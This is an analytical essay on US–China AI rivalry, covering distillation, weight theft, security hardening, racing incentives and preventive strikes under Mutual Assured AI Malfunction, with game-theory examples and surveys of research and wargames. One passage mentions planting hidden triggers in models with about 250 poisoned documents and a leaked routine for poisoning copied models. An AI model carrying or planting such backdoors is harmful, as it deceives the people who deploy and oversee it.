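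The United States began something like this experiment in the autumn of 2026, when American labs tightened their defences against distillation and the government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That delay would show dependence on foreign chips rather than foreign ideas. Because the two restrictions came almost together, we could not tell from a slowdown in 2027 how much Chinese labs had relied on distillation.

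Chinese organisations do not seem to be giving up on training their models with American models' answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not whether it has displaced other research, as espionage did in East Germany. Like Millidge, Interconnected expects the labs to manage without American models' answers, after a temporary setback for some.

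### A stolen model that can do research

In most of these cases, imitators lacked skill and had to hire someone like Samuel Slater or spend years learning. A stolen AI model that can do research might supply much of that skill. Thousands of copies could work at once, explaining training methods, finding out why runs had failed, writing software for unfamiliar chips, and proposing the next experiments.

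Such a theft would also create less dependence than distillation does, because a provider can close a distiller's account but cannot take back a stolen model. If that model were good enough to help build its successor, the thief might not need to steal again. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that past experience of technology theft applies to AI.

A leader whose model was stolen would still have that model, probably a newer one as well, and more chips to run them on. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the leader's advantage even if the computing gap stays the same. To overtake the leader, the follower would need something besides the stolen model, such as more electricity and data centres, better ideas from its own researchers, or a slowdown by the leader.

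The thief would also have to trust the stolen model. Lohn points out that researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using as few as 250 documents, and that code leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A government that feared such tricks might use a stolen model to answer questions but hesitate to use it to design the next one. Its engineers could check the model's work only if they had kept doing enough research themselves to notice problems.

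### Reach and the frontier

Whether copying keeps Chinese labs behind may matter less to them than Americans assume. Lohn argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable AI regardless of cost, and hope it will eventually improve itself. Chinese companies, in his view, want their models to be widely used. They offer free models that are good enough for many purposes and cost less to develop, which takes customers from American companies and weakens American influence over other countries' technology. He warned against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the frontier. China blocks American AI services at home and has restricted purchases of American chips. A government that cared only about having the best model soon would be unlikely to do either.

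If Lohn is right, being a fast follower is a reasonable strategy in itself. A company that gives away a model three months behind the best can win users worldwide while its American competitors pay for the failed experiments. The company would still have a reason to copy, but less reason to take great risks to steal an unreleased model.

Kimi K3 fits this description only partly. Moonshot gave the weights away, and Axios reported that the model cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on its office tasks and took nearly an hour for each. Both can be true if Moonshot charges less per token but K3 uses many more tokens. K3 was slow and expensive to run and came second in the world, so it looks more like an attempt to reach the frontier than a cheap product for everyone.

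The Chinese government may also be moving towards a serious push for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Epoch AI sees signs of this in the latest Five-Year Plan. If China is making that push, its officials would mind being a few months behind, even if Chinese companies lost few customers as a result.

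## How a one-sided limit on leads changes the incentives to race and to harden

How hard a country races depends on its stake, which is its payoff from winning minus its payoff from losing. A country with a stake of zero would be equally well off either way, so it has no reason to race.

In this illustration, with invented figures, the winner would lead by 7 months if nothing leaked. Leakage cuts an American lead to 3 months but leaves a Chinese lead at 7. Each month of lead is worth 1 to the leader and −1 to the other country. Under this one-sided cap, the United States gains 3 if it wins and loses 7 if China wins, while China gains 7 if it wins and loses 3 if the United States wins. Each country's stake, the difference between winning and losing, is therefore 10.

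| | American stake | Chinese stake |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Two-way cap of 3 months | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| One-sided cap | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

A two-way cap lowers each country's stake in the race by 8 and a one-sided cap lowers it by 4, so a one-sided cap reduces the incentive to race by half as much. The one-sided cap clearly favours China, because China never trails by more than 3 months, but China's stake is still no larger than that of the United States.

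The stakes are equal only because a month ahead is worth as much as a month behind costs. If months behind count double, the American stake is 3 + 14 = 17 and the Chinese stake is 7 + 6 = 13. If months ahead count double, the figures swap. In general, if a is the value of a month ahead and b the cost of a month behind:

American stake − Chinese stake = (b − a) × (7 − 3)

A one-sided cap therefore gives the United States more reason to race than China if both governments fear losing more than they value winning, which seems more likely than the reverse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft and other limits on a lead should modestly lower the expected benefit of racing against a rival that holds back. In its revised payoff table, a country that races alone gets 3, the same as if neither raced, while the country that holds back gets 0 instead of 3. On those figures, a country's only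 reason to race is fear that the other will.

Some months of a lead may also matter more than others. If a decisive advantage required a lead of at least six months, a three-month cap on the American lead would make an American win harmless to China, but a Chinese win would still be decisive. If two months were enough, the cap would reassure neither country, because either could still gain a decisive lead.

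A larger stake leads to more racing only if effort can change the result. A crash programme that raised a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points would be worth 2.8 with no cap, 2 with a one-sided cap and 1.2 with a two-way cap. If the programme cost 1.5, it would be a bad investment only under the two-way cap, but if it cost 2.5, it would be a bad investment under either cap.

Research effort matters least when the natural lead is far above the cap. If the United States has a natural lead of 7 months but the cap limits it to 3, an extra month of progress by either country leaves the actual lead unchanged. China's own research would have to gain more than four months before the lead began to shrink. In practice, neither government knows the theft lag exactly, so both would still see some value in going faster.

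### Who pays for discovery

These stakes leave out the cost of research. Suppose discovery costs 4 and copying costs nothing. China then gets 7 − 4 = 3 if it wins and −3 if it follows, so its stake falls from 10 to 6. The United States cannot copy, because Chinese technology does not leak to it. It pays for its own research whether it wins or loses, so its stake stays at 10. But winning now gives it a lead of only three months, which is worth less than the research cost of 4, so its main reason to invest is to avoid falling 7 months behind. Leakage can therefore weaken investment on both sides, in China because copying is cheap and in the United States because discoveries bring a shorter lead.

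*One-way spillovers, endogenous innovator/imitator roles and research joint ventures* (Amir and Wooders, 1997) models companies in a similar position. Two identical firms invest in research and then compete in a market. They always end up doing different amounts of research, one as an innovator and the other as an imitator. The more research one firm does, the less the other wants to do, whereas in an arms race each side's effort provokes more from the other.

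A simple case shows why identical firms split into an innovator and an imitator. Suppose half of any gap in knowledge leaks to the firm that is behind. If the innovator has 10 units of knowledge and the imitator produces 4, the imitator ends up with 7. If the imitator produces 6, it ends up with 8, so two more units of research add only one unit to its knowledge. A firm that is ahead keeps the full benefit of its own research, though some of it also helps its rival. Extra research is therefore worth less to a firm just below its rival's level than to one just above it, and matching the rival exactly is never the best choice.

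Later models add qualifications. In *Endogenous Asymmetry and Cooperative R&D in Linear Duopoly with Spillovers*, Tesoriere (2009) found that the split lasts only if research is productive enough compared with the benefits of imitation. In *Endogenous heterogeneity in duopoly with deterministic one-way spillovers*, Gama, Maret and Masson (2018) found that more leakage need not reduce both firms' research, and that the imitator can end up better off than the innovator.

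"One-way" means something different in this literature from "one-sided" in the table above. In *Equal treatment and socially optimal R&D in duopoly with one-way spillovers* (Cosandier, De Feo and Knauff, 2017), know-how flows only from the firm that does more research to the firm that does less. Either firm could be the imitator, so these models resemble a two-way cap, under which whoever is ahead has its know-how stolen. Under a one-sided cap, only China can choose to imitate, and the United States has to innovate or fall behind. The models also leave out fear of domination, since their firms care only about profit.

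A closer match is Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a leading and a following country. The follower's progress each month is:

progress = own research + d × gap

Here d is the share of the gap that leaks each month, about a tenth in Gan's example. If the follower overtakes the leader, it stops learning from the other country, and nothing leaks back to the former leader. The follower in this example starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from leakage. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because leakage shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it relies more on its own research.

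This weakens one reason for the United States to race. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American discoveries, an American pause would be safer than the measured lead suggests. But Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how quickly it would catch up, not from measurement. A leader that slows below the pace the follower can manage on its own would still lose its lead unless it finished first.

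Gan (2026) also models competition between companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to that pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. This is the extreme case of the cap argument, with a lag of zero in every direction. If findings flowed only from American labs to Chinese ones, a Chinese lab could still get ahead, and the race would continue.

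### How much caution a close race allows

Racing is dangerous mainly because competitors may skip safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that differ in capability and each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The quantity e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team chooses:

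safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The second team could finish first only by being less safe than the leader by at least the size of the lead. If the leader is cautious enough, the second team will find that sacrifice worthwhile, so the leader keeps its caution below that level.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If theft halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. But theft may also make losing less bad, which lowers enmity. If enmity halves too, safety stays at 0.5. The effect of leakage in this model therefore depends on whether the trailing side's dread of losing shrinks in proportion to the lead. If a government thinks losing by three months is nearly as bad as losing by seven, leakage only makes the leader more reckless. Under a one-sided cap, this danger applies when the United States leads,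 while China would have more room for caution if it led.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1, when capability and caution matter about equally, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. This counts against habryka's hope that rivals who could see each other's models would race less, although his worry was about teams that overestimate each other, which the teams in this model don't do.

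A close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two countries that gain knowledge over time. In each period a country can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Each country loses 1 in a disaster and between 0 and 1 if its rival wins, depending on the level of enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the country behind has little chance of winning with what it has, that country waits, and a clear lead is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the country behind has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles on the most powerful version, and the risk of disaster falls once it catches up.

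An experiment supports part of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. These were individuals playing a simplified game, so the result only suggests how governments might behave.

A one-sided cap on leads gives the two countries different incentives. While the United States leads, China can hope to catch up by theft, which gives it a reason to wait. If China leads, the United States is a capable rival that cannot expect to catch up that way, so it is more likely to gamble. But Stafford and colleagues also warn that a world without secrets would turn weak followers into capable ones, and that a country with a temporary advantage would have reason to use it quickly. An American government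 that expected to lose its lead in three months might deploy a model it would otherwise have tested for longer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two self-interested states would both pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, but racing is more tempting when the states are nearly level. Theft both reduces the advantage from winning and brings the states closer to level. They also found cases in which the leader pauses but the country behind keeps racing, because it sees a small chance to overtake and does not fear catastrophe enough to stop.

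Leakage also gives away discoveries the leader could have traded. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) show that a leader can sometimes persuade a rival not to race by sharing some of its discoveries. They model the arrangement on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The arrangement can enforce itself because the rival keeps up well enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. A rival that steals the discoveries promises nothing in return. The United States can bargain only with what China cannot already take, so better security would give the United States more to offer.

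### Theft, security and the time left for safety

In the illustration, each month that American hardening adds to the 3-month cap raises both stakes by 1. If the United States secured its labs well enough to keep a full 7-month lead, both stakes would return to 14. If Chinese technology instead began to leak as fast as American technology, both would fall to 6. Either change would put the two countries on equal terms, but winning would become more attractive under the first and less attractive under the second.

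Jordan similarly argued that gradual improvements in security make investing and racing more appealing, because fewer outsiders can steal the results. His argument left out the misuse of stolen models by criminals and others, which he accepted would strengthen the case for security.

tlevin's scenario in the LessWrong thread supports the opposite conclusion. The leading side has a model that automates 90% of AI research. It has enough computing power to train a much better model in four months and a superintelligent one four months later. The other side has obtained the weights but has only a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. On these central estimates the leader needs 8 months and its rival needs 40, which would leave plenty of time for caution.

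But neither side can be sure of those estimates, and each is terrified that the other will finish first. tlevin supposed that the leader could count on only 5 months before its rival had superintelligence. Without the theft, the rival would have needed at least another 12 months to build a similar model, so the leader could have counted on 17 months. It could then have spent more than half its computing power on safety, and had a year longer to negotiate an agreement and develop ways to check it.

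The 5 months seems to cover only one of the rival's two steps. Both steps together would take 10 months with theft and 22 without. The leader, which needs 8 months at full speed, would then have 2 months to spare after a theft and 14 without one. The theft still removes most of the time for safety work, but it no longer forces a desperate sprint. The scenario also depends on the leader being a poor judge of its rival's speed. If the leader could confirm that the rival needed about 40 months, the theft would be much less frightening.

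Another participant in the thread replied to habryka that what mattered was when very strong security would arrive, not whether it would. In their example, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, because the commercial benefits outweigh the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately, and the American government then locks the company down. Later models are secure, but China's research is now much faster too, so the United States races to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

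This sequence combines the worst parts of both situations. The theft leaves the two countries nearly level, and the lockdown means a future American lead would last, so both stakes go back up to 14. An earlier lockdown would have produced the same stakes but kept the United States well ahead. Continued leakage would have kept the countries close but held the stakes at 10.

The reply is persuasive about the companies. The risk of theft has not put their investors off, so better security would remove little restraint. habryka's argument is stronger for a government deciding whether to start its own crash programme. But that decision would probably come after companies had built the models that made the programme look worthwhile. If a lockdown is likely at that point anyway, it would be better to lock down earlier.

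### Why companies harden too little

A company pays the full cost of its security, but if a foreign intelligence service steals its weights, the country bears most of the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) compares the threats labs face to those defence contractors face. But defence contractors work for a customer that demands security and pays for it, while most of a lab's customers want a better model soon.

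Competition also weakens the incentive to spend on security. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company can move up in a race by spending less on safety and security, which gives its competitors reason to do the same. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' commitments vary, as one would expect, and that some have made no public commitment on security.

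One company's security effort may also do little for the country. Suppose the lab with the best American model raises its theft lag from 3 months to 12. A second lab is two months behind it and still has a theft lag of 3. China can then match the best model after five months by stealing from the second lab. The first lab has added nine months to its own theft lag but only two to the country's. It may still be satisfied with the result, because the theft now hits a competitor instead.

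*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how defences lose value as attackers invest in AI and adapt to those defences. A company that reaches a high standard of security must therefore keep spending to maintain it.

Companies harden their systems where leaks hurt their sales, as OpenAI and Anthropic did against distillation. They have less reason to guard against leaks to foreign intelligence services, although the country has more to lose from those leaks.

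A common standard would solve part of this, because no company would fall behind its competitors by meeting it. On 29 September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. The government could also pay for security, or make it a condition of defence contracts.

A government might in turn harden more than is good for the two countries combined. In the illustration, each extra month of American lead gives the United States 1 and takes 1 from China, so the total doesn't change, but both countries have more reason to race. The extra month helps both only if the leader uses it for safety or negotiation. When deciding how much to spend on security, an American government would count its own gain but might ignore the effect on Chinese racing.

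### Why China might harden while it is behind

A country that is behind has few model secrets worth stealing, so security makes more sense as preparation for a future lead than as protection for what it has now. If China thinks it has a one-in-four chance of leading by 7 months, preventing leaks that would cut that lead to 3 months is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 month of expected lead to it today. It cannot wait until it is ahead to start, because strong security takes years to build and American agencies could by then have informants inside the labs.

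China can also benefit from secrecy immediately. It may want to hide how close it is to the United States, to avoid provoking a bigger American effort, or how far behind it is, to avoid looking weak in negotiations. Secrecy also makes its projects harder to sabotage.

The Chinese government can also force companies to adopt security measures they would not choose, by collecting passports or refusing export licences. The gap between what companies do and what the government wants is therefore probably smaller in China than in the United States.

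For now, Chinese hardening adds little to either country's stake in the race, because Chinese labs publish many of their best models. If the Chinese government stopped the releases after China took the lead, the security already in place would make that lead last. An American official who expects this has reason to race today, even while Chinese models are free to download.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

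Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in these games.

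Late in the games, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking and could steal its rival's research. Labs and governments sometimes pooled their defences against an expected attack, but the attack could still succeed. A theft on the final turn changed the race immediately. It led to escalation in some games and negotiations in others, while in the rest both blocs deployed their systems.

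Players raced despite frequent theft. The facilitators also saw companies race almost every time all research was public, although Gan's model predicts that full publication would slow them down. One likely reason is that public research does not make companies equal in the game. They still compete for researchers and computing power, and to be first to pursue each new advance. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

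In the games, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, while players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to plan together without being told to. That fits the idea that China would find it easier to make its companies harden.

These games are weak evidence about real governments. The designers wrote hacking into the rules and let dice decide whether attacks succeeded, and players who lose face no consequences. The lessons also come from facilitators' recollections and notes, not from a comparison of games with and without theft. A fairer test of the cap argument would run the same scenario in three versions: one where nobody can steal, one where both blocs can, and one where only the Chinese bloc can. If the cap argument is right, players should race least when both blocs can steal.

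## How a one-sided limit on leads changes the incentives to strike

A government that fears losing a race can speed up or try to stop its rival from finishing. A preventive strike might start a war, so a government needs a strong reason to launch one. The bargaining theory of war describes such a reason.

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one side is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to keep its promises later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war in this way even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

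Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries share something worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning today and would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. Next year its chance will be 10%, and it will have to accept whatever its rival offers. It expects that offer to be nothing, so peace is worth at most 100 to it, even if the rival gives up everything this year, and it attacks. The rival would promise it 30 next year to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep the promise when the time came.

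If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 50%, a war next year would still be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to it, and the rival would have to offer at least that much. The declining country could get up to 130 by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack. Theft could reduce the incentive to attack in an AI race in the same way, by keeping the shift in power small.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added the problem of detecting a power shift in advance. In their theory, power shifts because a country chooses to build up its arms. If a rival would detect the build-up and attack to stop it, the country does not start. War becomes possible when the build-up might be hidden, because the rival may attack on suspicion. They use this to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

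### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, through methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first. But under MAIM a state would attack before its rival succeeded, not in retaliation, so Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

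Delaney divides the prediction into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

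Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works as its proponents predict. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The first premise may assume too much about what Chinese leaders believe. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government could fear an American AGI without wanting its own, but only if it took the idea of AGI seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss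 superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also cite a more recent argument by Fearon that countermeasures could defeat attempts to use AI to disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, even a long lead would shift power less than many people fear.

Leakage mainly affects the second premise. Delaney thinks China may not attack if it expects to follow quickly, or to keep stealing weights while AI is rapidly improving itself. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney likewise think theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

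### A threshold for striking

A follower gains more from a successful strike if it expects to trail by longer. If a successful strike removes the whole gap, the follower should strike only when the gap exceeds:

threshold in months = cost of striking ÷ (chance of success × harm per month behind)

Suppose that the follower loses 1 unit for each month it is behind, a strike works half the time, and the expected loss from retaliation is 2.5 units. The threshold for striking is then 5 months. The table applies this threshold to the leads from the previous section's example, where the winner would lead by 7 months without leakage and by 3 with it.

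| Leader | Does its technology leak? | Follower expects to trail by | Does the follower strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | 7 months | Yes |
| United States | Yes | 3 months | No |
| China | Yes | 3 months | No |
| China | No | 7 months | Yes |

Under a one-sided cap, only the second and fourth rows apply. Leakage protects the United States from attack while it leads, but China's tighter security would leave a Chinese lead long enough to provoke an American attack. China could avoid this by continuing to publish its best weights, which would cap its lead as effectively as theft would. But it could stop publishing at any time, so the United States would have to trust a promise from a rival that was growing stronger, which is the problem Fearon and Powell described.

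The threshold also depends on the type of attack. Cyberattacks are cheaper than missile strikes and easier to deny. If sabotaging a training run through the network had an expected cost of only 0.5 and worked a quarter of the time, the threshold would be 2 months, and China would attack even when it expected to trail by 3 months. The weak security that lets thieves copy a model may also let saboteurs damage it. Theft therefore protects the United States more from missiles than from hackers. The hackers might still hold back, because a country planning to steal the next American model has a reason not to ruin its training.

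### Whether China could rely on theft

Much of the reassurance depends on theft keeping pace with research, because a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the 5-month threshold means five months of progress at today's pace, a 3-month theft lag exceeds it once research is about 1.7 times as fast. At ten times today's speed, China would need to get each stolen model running within about 15 days to stay within the threshold. Copying a 2-terabyte model in that time requires about 12 megabits per second, twelve times the rate in the earlier example of an intruder trying to avoid notice.

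China would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each theft has an 80% chance of working, the chance that four in a row all work is only 41%. But theft does not have to be certain to work to keep China's expected lag below the threshold. If China expected to trail by 3 months when theft worked and by 7 when it failed, its expected lag would stay below the threshold as long as it thought theft more likely than not to work. A cautious government might still plan for the 7-month lag.

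A single theft would reassure China only briefly, because its chip shortage slows its research. With a fifth of America's computing power, China might do research at about 45% of American speed, the middle case in the earlier comparison. At that speed, if China is 3 months behind after a theft, it will be more than 5 months behind within four months unless it steals again. Even if it steals every model promptly, it can run fewer copies than America can, so a 3-month gap in models might feel longer to Chinese generals.

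Russia is in a worse position than China because it lacks both a competitive AI industry and the chips to make good use of stolen weights. Delaney suggests that it may therefore have more reason to attack American AI projects. Leakage that reassures China could do little to reduce Russia's fear.

### A leader that expects to lose its lead

A leader might also strike to keep its rival from catching up. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

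If this argument is right, leakage gives the leader a motive to attack and takes one away from the follower. In the illustration, theft cuts the United States' lead from seven months to three. An attack on the Chinese data centres running the stolen model might restore the lost four months. If China led and its technology did not leak, it would have less need to protect its lead this way. A one-sided limit therefore reduces China's reasons to strike whether it is ahead or behind. The United States would have a reason to strike in either position, to keep its own lead or to prevent a Chinese one.

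The United States probably has only a weak reason to strike while it is ahead. According to a revised version of the RAND paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, attacks are most likely when leaders expect "durable first-mover advantages". A lead that theft keeps erasing is not durable, so it is less worth a war. If the American government wanted to keep its lead, securing its own labs would be much safer than bombing China's.

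An American strike on a China that leads in AI is easier to imagine, because an American analyst has publicly proposed preparing for one. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August, Jacob Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse the decision to halt a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. Wilkins (2026) reported the proposal a week later in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, reports that Stokes's options include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has built AGI. It quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them.

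Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That would give the United States an alternative to striking, similar to the one China has now. But according to 华侨网, he concedes that for decades the American government has not been organised to steal technical secrets. A think-tank report is not government policy, and Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Still, his recommendations fit the fourth row of the table, where a country that cannot count on stealing its rival's technology has more reason to consider force.

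### The danger before a lockdown

Tighter American security would take away China's reassurance. *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that better security makes losing the race worse for the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of either disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

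The most dangerous time may be after China learns of a coming lockdown but before the United States completes it. Suppose the new security would raise China's expected lag from 3 months to 7. It would also halve the chance that sabotage through the network succeeds, from 50% to 25%, which would double the threshold for striking.

| | China expects to trail by | Threshold | Does China strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
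| No lockdown planned | 3 months | 5 months | No |
| Lockdown under way | 7 months | 5 months | Yes |
| Lockdown complete | 7 months | 10 months | No |

Halfway through the lockdown, China already expects the longer gap but can still attack fairly easily. If China is willing to use missiles, better network security does not raise the threshold for an attack, and the danger lasts until the United States moves or protects its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to be easily put underground.

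Stealing everything it can before the lockdown takes effect would be easier for China than attacking. An announced lockdown is therefore more likely to cause a surge in theft than a strike. The theft would not reassure China for long, though, because a stolen model loses its value within months.

The United States could avoid much of the danger by hardening early, while its natural lead is short. If the natural lead were only 4 months, a lockdown would raise China's expected lag from 3 months to 4, still below the threshold. A lockdown after AI had sped up research would raise the lag much further, and all at once. Secrecy is less promising, since Delaney expects China to follow developments inside American projects closely.

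Promises could replace some of the lost reassurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that such promises are hard to believe because the United States could gain enormously by breaking them once it had overwhelming power, and because its intentions could change with its leaders. One remedy they consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American models behave.

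Patell and Guest add that rivals who think an American advantage would be temporary need less reassurance, because an American promise only has to hold until they catch up. If China expects to catch up by theft in three months, it has to trust the United States for only that long, rather than for the longer time it would need without theft. If China led and kept its technology secure, its own promise would have to hold for longer, and Americans would find it hard to check.

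Another approach is to make being behind less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If these measures halved the harm of each month behind, the threshold would double from 5 months to 10, and a 7-month lag would no longer justify a strike. Unlike theft, resilience would help whichever country fell behind.

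### What each side can see

The examples so far assume that the follower knows how far behind it is. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a new algorithm may matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. An American analyst might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model architecture until it was too late. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, though China's open models offset this a little.

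Suppose that 10 of every 100 worrying signs come from a project that is about to gain a dangerous lead. Suppose also that the United States, which can't see Chinese labs well, identifies 80% of the dangerous cases but raises an alarm over 20% of the harmless ones. China, which sees American labs better, identifies 95% of the dangerous cases and raises an alarm over 5% of the harmless ones.

| Out of 100 cases | American view of China | Chinese view of the United States |
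|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects identified | 8 | 9.5 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 2 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 18 | 4.5 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 69% | 32% |

The figures are invented, but a country with a poorer view of its rival will tend to make both mistakes more often. It may attack a harmless project, or discover a dangerous one too late for negotiation or mild sabotage. China's secrecy could therefore put it at risk by making American officials more likely to overestimate its AI capabilities. Those officials might also underestimate them, as Washington's surprise over DeepSeek suggests.

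Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just under MAIM. They also reject the objection that deterrence needs an exact red line. They note that nobody has published how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested it. They propose sabotage when a large fleet of AIs starts designing its own successors without human help, and expect that stage to last months or years, long enough for rivals to react.

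Their reply is fair about the source of the problem, but it does not make Chinese labs easier to observe. Many AIs doing research inside a closed lab could look from outside much like AIs serving customers, since both keep the same chips busy. The threat would then deter American projects, which China can watch, better than Chinese ones.

Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want American labs to reach level 5 on RAND's security scale, because weaker security lets rivals see what the labs are doing and makes cyberattacks work well enough that nobody needs missiles. For people who would rather the United States raced ahead, Delaney suggests hardening data centres, threatening severe retaliation, and finding credible ways to assure China that the United States will not crush it.

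The advice to stay below level 5 assumes that both countries do so. If only American labs stay penetrable, China can watch and disrupt an American project, but the United States can't do either to a Chinese one. Other capable states could also penetrate the American labs, and some of them might misuse a stolen model.

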